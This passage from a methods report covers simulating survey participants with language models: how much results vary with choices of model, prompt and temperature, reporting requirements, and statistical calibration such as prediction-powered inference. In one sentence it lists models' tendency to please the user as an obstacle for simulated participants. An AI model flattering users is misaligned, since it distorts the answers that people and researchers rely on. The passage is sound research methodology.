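Building a simulated sample means choosing a model, a temperature, the personal details to include, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices matter by simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways. These people had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one comparing feelings towards Black and White Americans.

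Among the people, the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Small changes were enough to alter the conclusion. With GPT-3.5, detailed demographics and one question at a time, only the temperature differed between these results:

| Temperature | Correlation between the scales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| People | 0.26 |

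A researcher who used a temperature of 1 would report an excellent match, while one who used 1.5 would report a relationship in the wrong direction. No set-up was best at everything. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

The human benchmark was noisy too. With only 85 people, the 95% interval for the real correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins repeatedly split the people in half and checked how well one half predicted the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, against 0.26 for the simulations, so the simulations did about as well as a sample of 42 people. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation set-up predicted the correlation better than the human half did. With a benchmark this small, a researcher who tries enough set-ups will almost always find one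 that looks as good as real people.

The set-up that most often beat the human half used GPT-5 nano without demographic information. It had no information about these particular people, so it could not have been simulating them.

Cummins also reanalysed part of Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 study, using 66 alternative set-ups. The match between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Even if the original choices were sound, a reader who sees only one of these results cannot tell where in the range it lies.

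Ludwig and colleagues found the same problem when they used models to label financial news headlines as good or bad for a company. The estimated relationship between the labels and share prices changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which of five models and nine prompts they used.

Researchers can fix a small set of models and prompts before seeing any human results, run them all and report the whole range. They can also choose the set-up that best matches one set of human data, provided they test it on another. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, warns that when researchers add variety through the prompt, they choose that variety themselves, so it misses the unforeseen differences that a human sample would reveal.

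### Can better models solve the problem?

Many researchers expect these checks to get easier to pass. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that compared language models with human participants and identified five obstacles: too little variety, bias in how models portray groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They think all five are tractable, since most of the studies used only a few of the available methods. For example, they suggest asking the model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of answering as a participant. This fits Zheng and colleagues' later finding that models predict effects better than they reproduce them when playing participants.

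Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulations are already useful for pilots and exploratory work, and that complete simulated studies may follow. Their best evidence is how fast language models improved at predicting the results of survey experiments. On a correlation adjusted for noise in the human results, two versions of GPT-3 scored −0.09 and 0.25, GPT-3.5 scored 0.82 and GPT-4 scored 0.91. Members of the public scored 0.84.

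Newer models haven't improved steadily on the measures that matter most for simulating human participants. In the Qwen family, for example, instruction tuning reduced the fit to human behaviour more in newer models than in older ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the most capable models they tested stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

Only three of the 53 studies tested simulations on data that the model could not have seen, and only one of those, the study of survey experiments, also compared the model with human forecasters. That study did not report how the model did on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most valuable. The review ends in May 2025, and later work has begun to add tests on new data. Manning and Horton tested their prompts on new games, and Verasight froze its Senate forecasts before the election. Anthis and colleagues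 want researchers to register a model's predictions publicly, next to those of human experts, before collecting the data.

Other critics doubt that better models would be enough. According to Hullman and colleagues, Crockett and Messeri (2025) argue in *AI surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science* that historical and structural conditions limit how far simulated participants can generalise. One such condition is that the training data don't represent humanity. People who write little online, or whose writing wasn't included in the data, contribute little to what a model learns.

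Anthis and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that theory can resolve them only in part, so experiments are needed. Human samples are often unrepresentative too, as when psychologists rely on their own students. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers can learn from a model without understanding it, as long as they measure its errors against human responses and correct them.

This is a good answer wherever researchers can recruit a human sample. It's weaker for the hard-to-reach groups that Crockett and Messeri's argument is mostly about, because researchers would still have to recruit people from those groups to measure the model's errors. Correction also cannot fix the choice of topics. Simulation works best for short texts and fixed answers, so researchers may favour such questions over field studies or research on tone of voice or gesture. Messeri and Crockett call this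 an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable idea when they are exploring only those that suit the tool.

### What a report must state

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) defines simulated respondents by their profiles, questionnaire, model, method of eliciting answers and reference population. Leaving out any of these makes a result impossible to interpret. A reader who has to decide whether to rely on the result needs to know more:

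1. Whether the simulation explored ideas or supports a conclusion about people, and which people.
2. The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and other settings, and whether the model could search the web.
3. Where the personas came from and how they represent the population.
4. The full prompts, including the order of questions and answer options and anything the model remembered from earlier answers.
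5. The human benchmark: who answered, when, how the researchers recruited them, how many there were, and how consistent their answers were.
6. The quantity that had to match, the largest acceptable error, and the date on which the researchers fixed both.
7. Every model and prompt they tried, including those they dropped, with the range of results.
8. Which human data they used to choose the set-up and which they kept for testing it.
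9. Whether the human study was public before the model's training cutoff, and what tests for leakage found.
10. The scores of simple baselines on the same data, such as random answers and a demographic lookup table.
11. How often the simulation produced effects where people showed none.
12. The average and spread of the answers within each group that matters to the decision, next to the human figures.
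13. How many answers the model refused to give or gave in an unusable form, and what happened to them.
14. Any correction based on human answers, with the results before and after it.
15. Where readers can find the raw answers and code.
16. Whether anyone involved sells simulations or competing surveys.

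## Correcting simulated answers with a sample of human answers

Simulating 10,000 residents gives a precise estimate that may be biased. A poll of 500 randomly chosen residents is less precise but right on average. Statistical calibration combines the two samples, using the human answers to correct any bias and the simulated answers to make the estimate more precise than the poll alone.

### Correcting an average

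The calculation takes four steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Ask 500 randomly chosen residents the question. Their answers average 2.9 on the five-point scale.
2. Simulate the same 500 people. The simulated answers average 3.5, which is 0.6 too high.
3. Simulate another 10,000 randomly chosen residents with the same model and prompt. Their answers average 3.4.
4. Subtract the error from the large simulated average: 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8.

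The corrected average is lower than the 500 residents' own average because the model's simulated answers for those 500 averaged slightly higher than its answers for the other 10,000. The poll therefore probably reached a few too many supporters of the plan, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from the human average.

That adjustment is worth making only if the simulated answers distinguish supporters from opponents. If they barely do, the 0.1 is mostly noise. Prediction-powered inference, the best-known method of this kind, can allow for this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ, which *PPI++* (2023) introduced:

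corrected average = human average + λ × (average of the *N* simulated answers − average of the *n* simulated answers)

Here *n* is 500 and *N* is 10,000. With λ = 1 the result is 2.8, as above. With λ = 0.2 it is 2.88, and with λ = 0 it is 2.9, the plain human average.

The estimate stays valid even if the model is badly biased. Both simulated averages come from the same model and from random samples of the same town, so they are equal on average over many repetitions. If the simulation is 0.6 too high, that error is in both averages and cancels in the subtraction. This holds for any fixed λ.

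Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the most precise weight as

λ = Cov(*h*, *s*) ÷ [Var(*s*) × (1 + *n*/*N*)]

where *h* is a human answer and *s* the simulated one for the same person. The researcher estimates it from the *n* people who have both. If the simulated answers are unrelated to the human ones, the covariance is about zero, so λ is too, and the estimate falls back on the human average. Under-dispersion does no harm either. If simulated residents vary half as much as real ones, λ doubles to make up for it.

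### What the simulated answers are worth

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between human and simulated answers across people. The simulated answers account for a share ρ² of the variance in the human answers. With a very large *N*, the researcher knows the simulated average for the whole town almost exactly, so this share no longer contributes to the sampling error. The rest still does:

variance of the corrected average = (1 − ρ²) × Var(*h*) ÷ *n*

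An ordinary poll has a variance of Var(*h*) divided by the number of people. The corrected poll is therefore as precise as an ordinary poll of

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

people. For 500 residents, this gives:

| ρ | Worth with the best λ | Worth with λ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

The last column assumes that human and simulated answers have the same spread. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the spreads are equal, fixing λ at 1 makes an estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation unless ρ is above 0.5.

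The digital twins in the Columbia mega-study had a correlation of about 0.2, which would make a poll of 500 people about as precise as a poll of 520. To get even that gain, the council would need equally detailed data on the extra residents it simulates. With demographics alone, the correlation was 0.145, and the poll would be as precise as one of 511 people.

This formula needs the correlation across people who read the same text, not the much higher correlations reported across experiments. GPT-4's 0.85 from the survey experiments is a correlation across treatments, so using it here would make 500 people appear to be worth about 1,800. A model could rank forty messages perfectly but give the same answer for every resident who reads a given message, and it would then add nothing to the human sample.

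A small human sample causes another problem. *PPI++* presents the tuned estimate as never worse than one from human answers alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee applies only to large samples. The researcher has to estimate λ from the same few people, and errors in λ add noise. For answers that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if

ρ > 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2)

With 500 people the threshold is 0.045, so a simulation with a correlation of 0.2 would improve the estimate. With 20 people the threshold is 0.24, and the same simulation would make the estimate worse.

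### Treatment effects

To correct a treatment effect, the researcher needs simulated answers in each condition. The council would correct the average among residents who read about the playground, correct the average among those who did not, and subtract the second from the first. It can use a different λ in each condition, which helps if the model predicts one group's answers better than the other's.

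Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive a family of such estimators. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven. One uses only the human answers. The other six combine three ways of weighting the simulated answers (λ fixed at 1, one λ for both conditions, or one for each) with two ways of simulating the extra people (in one condition or in both). Simulating each person in both conditions lets the researcher average the differences between each person's two answers. These differences usually vary less than the answers themselves, because a simulated resident who dislikes the plan tends to dislike it with or without a playground. Simulating people in both conditions therefore requires fewer of them.

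The package also splits a budget. In the worked example in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a researcher has $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent:

| Method | People | Extra simulated people | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0595 |
| λ fixed at 1, one condition each | 951 | 24,500 | 0.0443 |
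| Separate λs, one condition each | 960 | 20,000 | 0.0438 |
| Separate λs, both conditions | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0431 |

At least 95% of the money goes to human participants under every method. The choice among the three methods that use simulations matters little here, and the best of them is as precise as a human-only study of about 1,900 people.

Those savings come from invented data, where simulated and human answers correlate at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same prices, the best plan for estimating a simple average would use about 993 people and 3,500 simulated ones. That is equivalent to about 1,025 people, so the simulation would save roughly $125. The guide also advises that any positive correlation helps, but Mani and colleagues' threshold contradicts this for small samples.

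Arbour and colleagues argue that experimenters don't need a special estimator at all. They can put the simulated answer into an ordinary regression, as they would a participant's age:

answer = constant + effect × condition + β × simulated answer

The coefficient β plays the same role as λ and shrinks towards zero when the simulation is uninformative. The simplest approach is to simulate every participant in the same condition, such as without the playground. If the researcher instead simulates each participant with the version they actually read, the simulated answers include the model's estimate of the treatment effect, and the regression would subtract part of the real effect. The researcher can prevent this by first subtracting from each simulated answer the average simulated answer to that version over all participants.

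### Measured savings

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" alongside human ones, and developed a way to choose the cheapest mix for a given precision. Hullman and colleagues report that in their test on moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the sample worth at most 11,275 human decisions, or about one extra human decision for every 78 simulated ones. At the prices in the budget example, the simulated decisions would cost $1,000 and save about $6,400, so a modest gain can still save money in a large study.

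Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested smaller samples, with 100 human answers to each of three US survey questions on calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Their models were GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models, all now old. Without correction, the four ways of simulating respondents missed the true average by 35–86%, averaged over the three questions. With a tuned λ, they missed by 3–5%.

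Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the plain human averages. Adding the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by 1–14%, depending on the question and method. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed λ at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32–43% on average.

Arbour and colleagues reanalysed two experiments from the Columbia mega-study, each with 600 people. The experiments tested whether people choose organ donation or green energy more often when it is the default. GPT-5.4 simulated each person from their full profile. The correlation between simulated and human answers was 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. The researchers estimated that using the simulated answers reduced the variance of the estimated effects by 2% and 14%, equivalent to increasing the sample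 from 600 people to about 613 and 695.

They also tried using the twin's answer in place of the one each person would have given in the other condition. For green energy, the human answers differed by 25 percentage points between the conditions, but this method gave a difference of 20 points in the opposite direction.

A conventional method did at least as well as the twins. Arbour and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick ten relevant scales from the earlier questionnaire, without seeing any results, and fitted a simple statistical model to them. This reduced the variance by 4% and 14%. In a separate test on an online search engine's ranking, using a language model's predictions of each user's behaviour reduced the variance by 1.3%, while using each user's past behaviour reduced it by 15.5%. The council might therefore gain more from asking residents how often they visit the library than from simulating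 them.

*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reports the most favourable figure, up to 20% fewer participants for the same precision. It cut existing studies down to 75 participants and combined several models' predictions with a standard estimator.

*Validating language models as study participants* (2025) attributes the modest gains partly to noise in human behaviour, which limits how well any model can predict it. Suppose people's answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with their own answers two weeks later. A simulation that captured everything stable about each person would then reach a ρ² of 0.6, and combining it with answers from 500 people would give the same precision as surveying 1,250 people without it. Current simulations are far below that limit, and so was XGBoost, the conventional machine-learning method in the mega-study. Its correlation stayed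 below 0.29, so combining it with 500 people's answers would give the precision of at most 546.

### What the correction requires

The method can work with an inaccurate model, as long as the error measured on the *n* people also applies to the *N*. Both groups must therefore come from the same population. If the 500 residents are volunteers from the library's mailing list, the correction pulls the simulated average towards what library users think. Weighting the sample to match the town can help, if the researcher knows how the two differ. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding simulated answers to human samples that overrepresented certain groups. This improved the estimated treatment effects only some of the time.

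The question, the model, the prompt and the settings must also be the same for both groups. If the company behind a chatbot updates it between the two runs, the difference between the simulated averages will include the effect of the update.

The model must not have trained on the human answers used for the correction. Suppose the council fine-tunes a model on its 500 answers and then simulates the same 500 people. The model may reproduce their answers almost perfectly, so the measured error is near zero, while its answers for the other 10,000 residents are still wrong. Choosing a prompt because it fits the 500 answers causes a milder version of the same problem. Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

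Leakage from published studies matters less here than for uncorrected simulations. A model that has memorised typical poll results has the same advantage in both simulated groups, so the subtraction still works.

Mani and colleagues found that using the same people to choose λ and to calculate the confidence interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend splitting the human sample in half, choosing λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

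### Subgroups, individuals and untested questions

A correction that works for a whole population can increase the error for some groups within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned model's estimates of calorie intake, the error shrank in six of seven subgroups but grew for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the researcher uses the human sample to model how the error varies with people's characteristics, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. The human sample must include enough people from each group to estimate that group's error.

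The correction therefore adds almost nothing for hard-to-reach groups. If a poll includes only 12 Black Republicans and ρ = 0.2, the formula gives an effective sample size of 12.5. By Mani and colleagues' threshold, the correction would make the estimate for this group worse if the correlation were below 0.32. For people in the past, there is no human sample to correct with.

The method also leaves the individual simulated answers unchanged, because it corrects only their average. The simulated residents are as alike as before and match real individuals just as poorly, so the council still couldn't use them to decide whom to contact.

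A correction also does not carry over to a question that nobody has been asked. Learning that a simulation is 0.6 points too favourable to closing the library reveals little about its error on parking charges. The same problem arises if the council tests only eight of its forty messages. If it picks the eight at random, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error across all forty. But the error for each of the other 32 remains unknown, and the council needs to know it to decide whether that message is better than the ones it tested.
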